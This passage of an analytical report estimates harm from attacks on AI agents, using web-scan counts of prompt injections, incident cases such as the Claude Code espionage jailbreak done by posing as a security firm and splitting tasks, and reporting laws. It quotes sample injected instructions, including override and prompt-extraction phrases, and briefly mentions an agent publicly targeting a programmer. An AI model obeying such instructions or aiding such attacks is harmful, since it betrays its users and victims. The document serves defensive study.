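Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia. They found places to improve, including security practices across government and the supply of cybersecurity workers, but did not attempt an overall score. They had no agreed standard for how much resilience is enough, some of the data were old, and they could not find an international cybersecurity index with usable detail. The framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks so far, and it describes resilience at a single point in time. *Assessing Company Contributions to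 Societal Resilience* (2026) extends it to AI agents.

More importantly, most of these indicators measure the resources needed for recovery, not recovery itself. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough guide to the supply of security professionals. A country could have plenty of programmers and still take months to restore its benefits payments. Estimating r directly is simpler. If an office has 1,000 disputed payments open on 1 March and 700 of those are still open on 1 April, it has repaired 30% in a month. Repeating the count after each wave of attacks would show whether the rate was falling.

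### Warning signs before a threshold

In the second model, the office takes longer to recover from small setbacks as it approaches its limit. In 2009, Scheffer and other researchers described this slowdown as a possible early warning of sudden change in many kinds of system, from lakes to financial markets. Slower recovery makes each month more like the one before, a pattern that Scheffer and colleagues later found in the Pueblo building records.

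The sign would be hard to see in records of AI attacks. In the model, the correlation between one month's damage and the next month's rises from 0.92 when h is 1 to 0.98 when h is 2.4. With five years of monthly figures, the typical error in estimating the lower value is about 0.05, nearly as large as the change. Weekly figures would help little, because measuring more often doesn't shorten the time needed to observe a slow recovery. The Pueblo records covered centuries, but agents that can spend money have existed for only a few years.

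The warning sign has further problems in social systems. A criminal campaign that lasts three months makes neighbouring months look alike even if every victim recovers within days. A new reporting rule can produce a trend by itself. If a government saw the sign and hired more staff, it might prevent the collapse, and the warning would then look like a false alarm. A sudden shock gives no warning. In the model, an office that has settled at 28 shows no further slowdown before a single attack adds 45 and pushes it over the threshold.

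Tracking recovery from one moderate attack would be quicker. Six months after the attack, the office with h = 1 would have repaired about 38% of the extra damage, and the one with h = 2.4 about 11%. The difference would be visible only if the attack were large compared with the usual monthly ups and downs and no other big attack followed within the six months. Investigators would also have to keep measuring long after the news coverage had ended.

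## What the record of attacks shows so far

Few attacks on AI systems have been large enough for anyone to measure the recovery from them. Researchers have found thousands of attempts and a handful of confirmed successes, but hardly anyone has published what an attack cost. Attempts are weak evidence of harm, because agents may never read a page with a hidden instruction or may ignore the instruction, and an agent that follows it may only write a silly summary.

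### Attempts on the public web

The best counts of attempted attacks come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google searched several monthly snapshots, each holding two to three billion mostly static pages. They used a program to find phrases typical of attacks, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each phrase fitted the rest of the page, and people checked what was left. These later steps were essential because most of the matching pages were articles and lessons about prompt injection.

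Many of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts at self-defence. One site's invisible text told AI assistants to change their tone of voice. Others promoted a business or asked AI systems to stay away, and one sent them to a page of text that never finished loading. The researchers found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude. Some pages carried commands to delete every file on the user's computer, but the researchers thought these commands were unlikely to work. They saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security specialists had published in 2025.

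Google reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, and the numbers could be small, such as a rise from 25 pages to 33, so it is hard to know how much to infer from the trend.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) and a colleague searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After discarding false alarms, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected machines. They then sorted all the injections by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

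| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not reuse this biography |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only positive reviews |
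| Steal information | 13 | Reveal the hidden instructions |

Very few of these injections resemble a hijacked payment. The first row includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes a database table. These and the 13 attempted thefts appeared on at most 151 pages, or about one in eight million of those searched. Like the hidden text in a CV, 48 of the real injections promoted job candidates.

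Site operators placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages, while visitors' comments accounted for under 2%. An operator who tells AI systems not to copy a biography is trying to override what the agent's user asked for, so this counts as an attack, though few people would call it a crime.

Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the prompts they had found to 13 models that were summarising web pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text did so in 8% of trials, while closed commercial models did so in five of 800. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The test covered only what models wrote, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools would have acted on the same text.

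These figures can be used to roughly check the illustrative estimate at the start, in which agents carry out a billion tasks a day. Suppose an agent reads 20 randomly chosen public pages per task. Agents would then encounter a page that tries to steal information or run a command about 2,500 times a day. If they obeyed 0.6% of the time, as the commercial models did, there would be about 15 successful attacks a day. At $500 each, the yearly harm would be about $2.8 million, compared with $18 million in the original estimate.

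Agents do not choose pages at random, and a thief who wants to catch shopping agents will put the text where they shop. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the most visited sites overall, but higher rates on some popular shopping and job sites. The true number of encounters could easily be ten times the estimate, but the yearly harm would still be less than $30 million.

### What the web scans miss

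Both studies used the Common Crawl archive, so they share its gaps. It leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also excludes private email, which OpenAI's test attacker used to get an agent to send a resignation letter. A site can show a harmless page to the archive's software and a poisoned one to an AI agent. Khodayari and colleagues say their list of phrases would miss injections in images, disguised wording and languages other than English. They describe their count as a lower bound.

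The snapshots are also old for a subject that changes this quickly. In July 2026, after both studies' data ended, Zscaler reported pages that tried to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Khodayari and colleagues mention that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, has seen injections that change from visit to visit, which a search for fixed phrases in an archive would tend to miss.

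The same study has some evidence on how long injections last. Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. This figure may overstate how long injections last, because it leaves out those that site owners had removed before October 2025. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in the visible structure of pages were gone, often because a job advert or other listing had expired.

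### Attacks that reached real victims

Public records contain far fewer confirmed successful attacks than attempted ones. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have victims and first-hand accounts, and a fourth came close.

The clearest case of prompt injection involved Cline, a coding assistant. The company used an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public, and instructions in a report's title could fool the agent. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February. Cline then shut down the agent but, by its own account, failed to cancel an exposed key for publishing its software. On 17 February somebody used that key to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the personal agent, without asking for it. People downloaded the altered version about 4,000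 times.

OpenClaw is not itself malicious, so most victims only had to remove it. If each download took up an hour of a programmer's time, at $100 an hour, the total cost was about $400,000. An attacker could have used the same access to install software that steals passwords, and the loss would then have depended on what those passwords protected.

The best-documented jailbreak had fewer targets and more serious aims. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers pretended to work for a security firm and divided the job into innocent-looking tasks, the method that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had tested in the laboratory. They broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80%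 to 90% of the work. The company spent about ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. It did not name the victims or estimate their losses, so outsiders can't judge how much damage the jailbreak caused.

In the case with the most victims, thieves used stolen access keys and did not need to trick a model. The keys belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and in August 2025 the thieves used them to copy customer records from those companies' Salesforce databases. Google's threat researchers counted more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The thefts began on 8 August, and Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, cancelled the keys on 20 August. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

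If the 700 organisations spent an average of 200 hours each on similar work at $100 an hour, the repairs cost $14 million. This estimate excludes harm to the people whose details leaked, which replacing the keys cannot undo. The Drift theft was an attack on an AI product in the everyday sense, but better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. Companies had given a chat agent standing access to their customer databases, and anyone with its keys had the same access.

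Amazon had a near miss in July 2025, when an outsider slipped instructions to wipe users' files and cloud resources into an official release of its coding assistant, Q. The affected extension had nearly a million installations. According to Amazon's security bulletin, an error in the planted code kept it from running, and the company found no damage to customers. If the code had worked on 1% of installations and cost each of those users $10,000, the loss would have been nearly $100 million. A typing mistake may therefore have prevented the costliest attack on an AI system so far, and supporters of the single-event view worry about depending on that kind of luck.

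None of these companies published a total cost. The cases are also a biased sample, because companies can report only the attacks they notice. In the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues with secretly compromised agents, only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. If people at work notice attacks at the same rate, about eleven attacks succeed unnoticed for each one that somebody notices. Most of the unnoticed attacks would probably be small, since large thefts tend to attract attention, but nobody has checked.

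### What the FBI's AI figure contains

Victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025. According to the FBI's breakdown, little of that money was lost through break-ins to computers.

| Type of AI-related complaint | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Fraudulent business emails | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
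| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Data breaches at organisations | 60 | $4.3 million |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked machines) | 12 | $0.7 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 |

The last four rows, which cover the crimes closest to breaking into a computer, add up to about $6 million, or 0.7% of the total. That is certainly too low, because the FBI says its ransomware losses normally leave out lost business, wages and equipment, and that some victims report no amount. Even so, most of the $893 million is money that people were persuaded to hand over, and about three-quarters of it involved cryptocurrency. People aged 60 or over made 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each.

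The list has no entry for a hijacked AI agent. A customer whose shopping agent paid a thief would probably file the complaint under card fraud or undelivered goods, and might not mention AI. The listed types come to about $799 million and 13,496 complaints, which leaves $95 million and nearly 9,000 complaints of the report's totals without a type. The report doesn't explain the gap. It also gives no AI-related figures for earlier years, so it can't show a trend.

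### The rise in autumn 2026

More recent evidence does show a trend, but in crimes committed with AI rather than attacks on AI systems. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, that rise had come. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, described attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security testers originally built these programs to test their clients' defences.

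The rise in AI-driven attacks seen by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began in September and affected several sectors, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The AI frameworks used in the attacks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Some of the attacks took services offline, and others gave intruders a foothold for later use, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. The NCSC's warning did not include a count of incidents or an estimate of losses.

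Japan has counts. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the national privacy regulator's figures for reports of unauthorised access to personal data:

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

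The daily rate in October was about five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's average. The number of people counted as affected since April reached about 260 million, twice Japan's population, because the regulator counted many people more than once. Six incidents, 0.3% of the total, each exposed the data of more than 10 million people and together accounted for at least 23% of the exposed records. This fits the heavy tail that earlier studies of data breaches found.

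It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools but gives no number. The regulator's figures cover break-ins of every kind and record when companies reported them, which may be weeks after they happened. A single flaw in widely used software can also produce hundreds of reports at once. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true total is higher.

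US agencies have warned of AI-enabled attacks without saying how many there have been. On 5 December the FBI announced that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. It did not say which agencies they had targeted (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the campaigns and advised organisations to have a person approve payments (Constantin 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

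ARTEX, the framework that both the FBI and the NCSC single out, shows how hard it is to withdraw such a tool. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) dates its release as a free testing program to July and its first known criminal use to August. GitHub no longer hosted it after 8 October. By late November, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than criminals. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

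The autumn figures are evidence against the most optimistic form of the absorption view. Organisations had tolerated old weaknesses for years because few attackers found them, and the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, now warns that attackers can find and exploit such weaknesses at scale. The banks in Vredenburgh's example were in a similar position. But the weaknesses have known fixes, and if the daily number of reports in Japan falls back within a year as companies apply them, the episode will look more like the early years of SQL injection.

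### How much of the harm needed a defeated safeguard?

Better protection against jailbreaks would prevent only the crimes that require a jailbreak. The NCSC attributes the fall in attackers' costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and attackers may not need a jailbreak to use either.

A criminal can download an open model, run it on a private machine and train it further until it stops refusing. No improvement to a commercial chatbot would prevent this, though it does defeat a safeguard in a broad sense if the developer's licence forbids criminal use. A reseller sells access to a commercial model through accounts that hide who is using it. This gets around identity checks and bans, but the model's own refusals still apply.

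Those refusals may not do much to stop an attack framework. Software for testing a company's defences sends the same requests whether or not the company has agreed to the test. A model that helps legitimate testers may therefore help a criminal who claims to be one, as Claude Code did in the case Anthropic reported. That case counts as a jailbreak because the attackers lied to get help that Anthropic forbids. If a model helps without checking for permission and the criminal never claims to have it, people could reasonably disagree about whether anyone has defeated a safeguard.

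Let L be the yearly losses from AI-assisted crime and s the share that depended on a defeated safeguard. The harm that passed through one is L × s. Three estimates of L have already come up, and they differ so much that the choice matters as much as the value of s:

| Estimate of yearly losses (L) | If s is 5% | If s is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FBI in 2025: $893 million | $45 million | $447 million |
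| Scaled up for unreported American crime: $6.3 billion | $315 million | $3.2 billion |
| Added worldwide by a public model like Mythos Preview, as modelled by Anterola and colleagues: $67.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $34 billion |

Even the largest result is about a third of the $100 billion threshold for large harm, and it comes from a model that includes no defensive use of AI, not from recorded losses. To reach the threshold, AI-assisted crime would have to cost $200 billion a year at a share of 50%, or $2 trillion at 5%.

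The share of losses in the FBI's report that required a jailbreak seems more likely to be near 5% than near 50%. Investment scams made up 71% of the money lost, and the methods the FBI describes for them can work without a jailbreak. If no investment scam needed one, the share could not exceed 29% even if every other crime did. The share could be higher for the break-ins of autumn 2026, since commercial models refuse many requests for help with hacking. Nobody has published the records that would settle the question, such as the conversations on seized computers.

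The table also overstates what perfect safeguards would save, because some criminals would find another way. If r is the share of the harm that would have happened anyway, the preventable part is

L × s × (1 − r)

If four out of five criminals who now use a jailbreak would switch to an open model and do just as much damage, the preventable part of the FBI's total would be $9 million at a share of 5% and $89 million at 50%. The fraction who would switch, r, will probably rise as open models improve. Jailbreaks would then matter mainly for tasks that only the strongest commercial models can do, and those tasks are also the ones that could cause a severe failure.

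Prompt injection differs from the attacks above. An attacker who hijacks someone else's agent needs that agent's access to money or data, which an open model on the attacker's own computer can't provide. Safeguards against injection therefore prevent a larger share of the harm they target, although much less harm from injection has been recorded so far.

### Size and trend

A fair estimate of the harm from jailbreaks in the United States is $45 million to $3.2 billion a year, with the lower half of that range more likely. The known cases of prompt injection would add little. The world total must be larger, but even five times the upper figure would be $16 billion. The financial harm from recorded attacks on AI systems is therefore well short of large harm to society. None of the four cases deprived millions of people of a basic service or left an institution unable to work for a year.

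How long that remains true depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point, and two rates from the record lead to very different estimates. Losses from all online crime reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, while Google's count of malicious injections grew at a pace that would triple it in a year.

| Yearly harm now | Years to reach $100 billion at 26% a year | Years if it triples every year |
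|---|---|---|
| $45 million | 33 | 7 |
| $3.2 billion | 15 | 3 |

Neither rate is a forecast. The first describes mostly conventional fraud, while the second covers web pages over only three months, and a threefold rise in crude injections need not mean a threefold rise in losses. Such growth also tends to slow once victims and banks respond, as it did with spam. But a defender who waits for losses to become obvious would have much less time to act at the second rate than at the first, and the data published so far are too limited to show which rate is more accurate.

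## What incident reporting can detect, and which findings would decide the question

A regular count of successful attacks would show which growth rate is closer to the truth, but no such count is public. Laws in California and the European Union now require some companies to report AI incidents. Lawmakers wrote them mainly for severe failures, so small attacks could increase for years without any being reported.

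### Why slow harm is hard to see

Li and colleagues say harm from everyday AI use can build up unnoticed because it attracts less attention than a catastrophe, its causes are hard to untangle, and its size is hard to measure. In their typical case, which involves no attacker, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted, and the assistant keeps agreeing. The same reasons apply to attacks, but to different degrees.

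Attacks are easier to detect than a gradual change in someone's confidence, which leaves nothing to inspect. A hijacked payment appears on a bank statement, but an agent that obeys hidden text and recommends a worse product may leave no sign that its user would notice. Small losses attract little attention even when they are visible. A single theft of $50 million would make the news, but 100,000 hijacked payments of $500 over a year probably would not, although the total loss is the same.

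It is fairly easy to establish what caused a single attack if the agent's owner keeps good logs, but much harder to establish what caused a slow decline. Li and colleagues describe a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be causing the isolation, the isolation may be the reason for using the assistant, or both. Similarly, attacks may have weakened an overloaded benefits office, or attackers may have chosen it because it was already weak. Researchers could tell which only if they had recorded the office's condition before the attacks began.

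The measurement problem applies almost fully to trust and to an institution's ability to work, and less to money. Averages can mislead for all three. Suppose banks handle 95% of agent transactions and schools handle 5%, and both start with the same losses per transaction. If the banks' losses per transaction fall by a fifth while the schools' triple, the overall average falls by 9%. Measuring each group separately would reveal the rise in schools' losses, though Li and colleagues warn that badly designed subgroup comparisons produce unreliable findings.

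They conclude that harms may be less visible without being less important. That is a good reason to collect better data, but it does not by itself support the accumulation view, since there would also be no visible harm if none existed.

### A test of eight reporting criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether reporting criteria would catch real AI incidents. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from older reporting systems in fields such as public health, finance and aviation:

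1. Causation. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how certain is this?
2. Scope. Does existing law exclude the incident, as it often does for military uses?
3. Immediate danger. Did a model help someone with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers an alarm before harm occurs.
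4. Pattern. Does the incident share a root cause with others in the same period? If so, assess them together.
5. Harm. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level four or five on a five-level scale?
6. Spread. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Irreversibility. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss. Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share?

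The researchers then applied these steps to ten incidents. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code by a group linked to China | Escalate | Immediate danger |
| Sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Combined harm |
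| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Combined harm |
| AI-written fake news funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Russian-linked websites that planted false claims in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
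| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Military use of AI to identify targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

The criteria worked reliably for severe incidents with a clear beginning and a clear role for AI, but less well for harm made up of many small parts. In the Grok case, thousands of users, acting separately, made sexualised images of people who had not consented, including children. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at level two or three, which would not trigger an alarm, but rate the millions of images together at level four or five. The framework caught the case only through its fourth criterion, which groups related incidents.

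The result also depended on judgement. When the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the Grok case nor the psychological harm reached level four in any category. Both reached level three in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining categories. Treating millions of abusive images as severe seems reasonable, though the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge such cases differently. The researchers also chose the ten cases and wrote the criteria themselves, so the exercise shows how reporting rules can fail but not how often they do.

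Only two of the ten cases are clearly attacks on AI systems. The espionage case relied on a jailbreak. In the other, a network of more than 280 websites published propaganda for AI developers to collect as training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. No single false answer would justify a report to a government. Gomez and colleagues also point out that intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and that even complete records from every AI company would not have revealed them.

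### What three laws require

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets the highest threshold. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes stolen weights or loss of control if either leads to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote wording that also counts property damage from stolen weights, but the definition that governs developers' reports does not. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

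The remaining category is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft. Three million separate hijacked payments of $500 would cost $1.5 billion, but nobody would be required to report them. It is unclear from the text whether they would count as a single incident if one poisoned web page had caused them all. The Grok images would not qualify, however many there were, because making them is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

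This narrow scope was deliberate. The California State Assembly said the reports were meant to track "severe or high-risk events", and requiring a report for every jailbreak would give officials too much paperwork. But the law does not require anyone to add up smaller incidents. From 2027, a state department must review each year which models and developers the law should apply to, but the review does not cover the definition of an incident.

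The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
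- serious harm to property or the environment

A single victim can be enough. But companies may struggle to apply the part about rights because, as Gomez and colleagues explain, they would first have to list every relevant duty, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in their data.

The Act's closest equivalent to a rule about patterns is its definition of a "widespread infringement". This is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people's collective interests in several member states, for example because one operator follows the same unlawful practice in at least three of them. The deadline for reporting one is two days instead of 15. A steady stream of attacks by strangers on many companies' agents would not obviously meet the definition, because it requires a breach of that kind of law. The Act also does not require companies to add up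 incidents that are individually too small to report.

Changes in 2026 have also delayed much of the reporting. The duty covers only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. In preparation for August 2026, the European Commission published a reporting form and draft guidance, partly to help detect risks early. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty will probably have little effect. Duties on general-purpose models still apply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes incident reporting.

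The same regulation addresses images like Grok's by banning AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Regulators can therefore judge a system once instead of assessing each image. This approach suits harms that lawmakers have already recognised, but it cannot reveal new ones.

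DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, shows that a reporting law can combine small incidents. Gomez and colleagues report that its rules require financial firms to group related incidents with the same root cause. They also list several size thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. If one flaw makes a bank's agent send 300 payments of €500 to thieves, the €150,000 total passes the loss threshold, although each payment is only 1/200 of that threshold.

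| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most powerful models | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Financial firms |
| Example of a threshold | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | One death | Losses over €100,000 |
| Does it combine small related incidents? | No | Not in general | Yes, if they share a root cause |

Combining incidents works only if somebody recognises the shared cause. A bank can do this for its own agent, but if the same hidden text hijacks agents at 300 companies and each loses €500, no company has a pattern to report. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act may help. A provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model must now report serious incidents directly to the EU's AI Office, and national authorities must pass on the reports they receive. The AI Office could therefore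 compare cases from many countries, but only those serious enough to be reported.

Both AI laws also mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues would require earlier reports when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the danger and its results. Countries already have to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. A similar rule for AI might have covered the failed attempt to wipe Amazon Q users' files.

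### Monitoring rates instead of incidents

Better rules for combining incidents would still miss continuous low-level harm that is spread across many people, with no single incident to report. If hijacked payments occur every hour in every country, an alarm triggered by their presence would sound constantly, while one that ignores them would not detect the harm at all.

Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some losses, sets a tolerance, and investigates when losses exceed it. The trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. For AI, the researchers want companies to agree on categories of harm, then measure those harms continuously before setting tolerances.

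For example, a company whose agents carry out 100 million tasks a day, with one successful attack per ten million tasks (the rate used in the illustrative sum), should expect about 70 successful attacks a week. Chance alone would push the count above 95 only about once in ten years, so 95 is a sensible tolerance. If the attack rate suddenly rose by 30%, the expected count would become 91, and about one week in three would exceed the tolerance. The company would probably be warned within a month.

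A slow increase is harder to catch, and catching it depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose successes grow by 1% a week and the company recalculates its baseline from the previous month. Each week's count stays close to the baseline, so the alarm doesn't go off, even though the rate rises by 68% in a year. With a fixed baseline of 70, the expected count would pass 95 after about 31 weeks. A company that wants to detect accumulation should therefore keep comparing current figures with those from an early period, even when the early figures seem out of date.

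The company should also track both the rate per task and the total. If the number of tasks doubles and the rate stays the same, each customer is as safe as before, but the fraud desk has twice as many claims to handle.

Agreeing on categories may take longer than doing the arithmetic. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both examples show that companies can estimate rates of harm when they want to, although neither concerns attacks. Gomez and colleagues note that the two measures overlap but don't match, so nobody can add them together. They also warn that companies will set their own baselines if nobody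 else does.

The EU could soon include such monitoring in its guidance under the AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how their systems perform, and the Commission must publish guidance on their monitoring plans by September 2027. The guidance will include a template, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as voluntary. A template with fields for rates, a fixed baseline and a tolerance would give regulators comparable figures.

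### How many reports it takes to detect a rise

Small counts vary by chance, so a rise in reported attacks may mean nothing. If attacks are independent, the number of recorded incidents needed in the first of two equal periods is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² / [2 × (√k − 1)²]

where k is the true rate in the second period divided by the rate in the first. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a 30% rise, k is 1.3 and the answer is about 200. If victims report only 5% of incidents, 4,000 must actually occur in the first period to produce those 200 reports.

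| True rise | Recorded incidents needed in the first period | Actual incidents if 5% are recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 33,000 |
| 30% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 78 | 1,600 |
| 100% | 23 | 460 |

The illustrative sum gave 36,500 successful attacks a year. If 5% were recorded, there would be five reports a day, and investigators who pooled them all would have 200 in 40 days. A company that suffered 1% of the attacks would need 11 years to collect the same number. Investigators with pooled reports could therefore detect a change within three months, while most companies would need decades to detect it in their own records.

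If failures tend to occur together, investigators need more incidents to detect a rise. When the variance of the count is ten times its average, they need ten times as many, or 2,000 to detect a 30% rise. A change in reporting habits is an even greater problem, because collecting more reports would not remove the error. If a well-publicised attack leads victims to report 6.5% of incidents instead of 5%, the count rises by 30% although nothing else has changed.

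Checking a random sample of agents' records would avoid this bias, because it would not depend on what victims notice. But if one attack succeeded per ten million tasks, auditors would have to examine about two billion tasks to find 200 successes. Only automated checks could cover that many, and they would miss some attacks. Auditors could plant harmless test attacks in the sample to measure how many the checks miss.

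### Finding the users who suffer most

Individual reports can be useful even when nobody knows what share of victims come forward. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find groups that make up a larger share of the reports than of the users. If a group's share of the reports is β times its share of the users, and its members are at most b times as likely as average to report a real harm, their true risk is at least β/b times the average.

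Suppose one shopping agent has 10% of all users but accounts for 25% of reported hijackings, so β is 2.5. If its users are up to 25% more likely than others to report a hijacking, b is 1.25. Dividing β by b gives them a risk at least twice the average. This result depends on the assumption about b, which cannot be checked using the reports.

The researchers tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. Three versions of the test, each set to flag groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports. The fastest would have flagged them on 22 February. When the researchers shuffled the order of the reports 100 times, the fastest version found a harmed group within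 100 reports every time, but the most cautious version did so only about 20 times.

Vaccines are an easier case than AI agents. Doctors' case studies had already suggested looking for myocarditis, and the government knew roughly how many people in each group had been vaccinated. Few outsiders know how many people use each AI agent or what they use it for. The method also compares groups, so it would miss a doubling of attacks that affected everyone equally. It could show that schools or older customers were being harmed unusually often, but researchers would need total counts to tell whether society as a whole was getting weaker.

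In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for systems that let anyone who uses a deployed AI system report a problem, and that pool these reports over time. Such reports can reveal problems that developers did not think to test for. SB 53 provides only a weak version of this. The public may report critical safety incidents, but the state has to review only the reports that developers send. Losing $500 to a hijacked agent also does not count as a critical safety incident.

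### What each view predicts

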